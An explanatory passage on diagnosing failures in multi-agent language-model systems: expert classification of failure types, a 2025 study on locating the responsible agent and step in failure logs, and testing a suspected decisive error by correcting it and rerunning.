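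The experts needed several rounds of discussion to agree on what each category meant. They then reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. People can therefore classify these failures consistently, but only after considerable training and a lot of reading. The researchers also tried simple repairs, such as clearer roles and a better arrangement of the agents, but many failures remained.

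Finding the exact mistake is harder than naming its type. Suppose a planner misreads a date at step 3, a searcher uses that date at step 8, and a checker approves the answer at step 20. All three steps look wrong in the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. By that definition, the decisive error in this example is probably step 3.

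"Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?" tested whether language models could find the agent and the step responsible for a failure, using failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the exact step. Giving the model the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while going through it one step at a time worked better for finding the step. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better, but longer logs also have more steps to search.

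To test whether the date at step 3 was the decisive error, a developer can correct it, rerun the remaining steps and see whether the answer changes. Reading alone can't replace this test. Models vary from run to run, so one success proves little. The evidence is much better if ten reruns with the original date all fail and eight of ten with the corrected date succeed. The test works when the date is in a message or tool result that the developer can edit. If the mistake is in private reasoning on a company's servers, an outsider can keep or discard all of that reasoning, as ARC Prize's two harnesses do, but can't correct individual lines.
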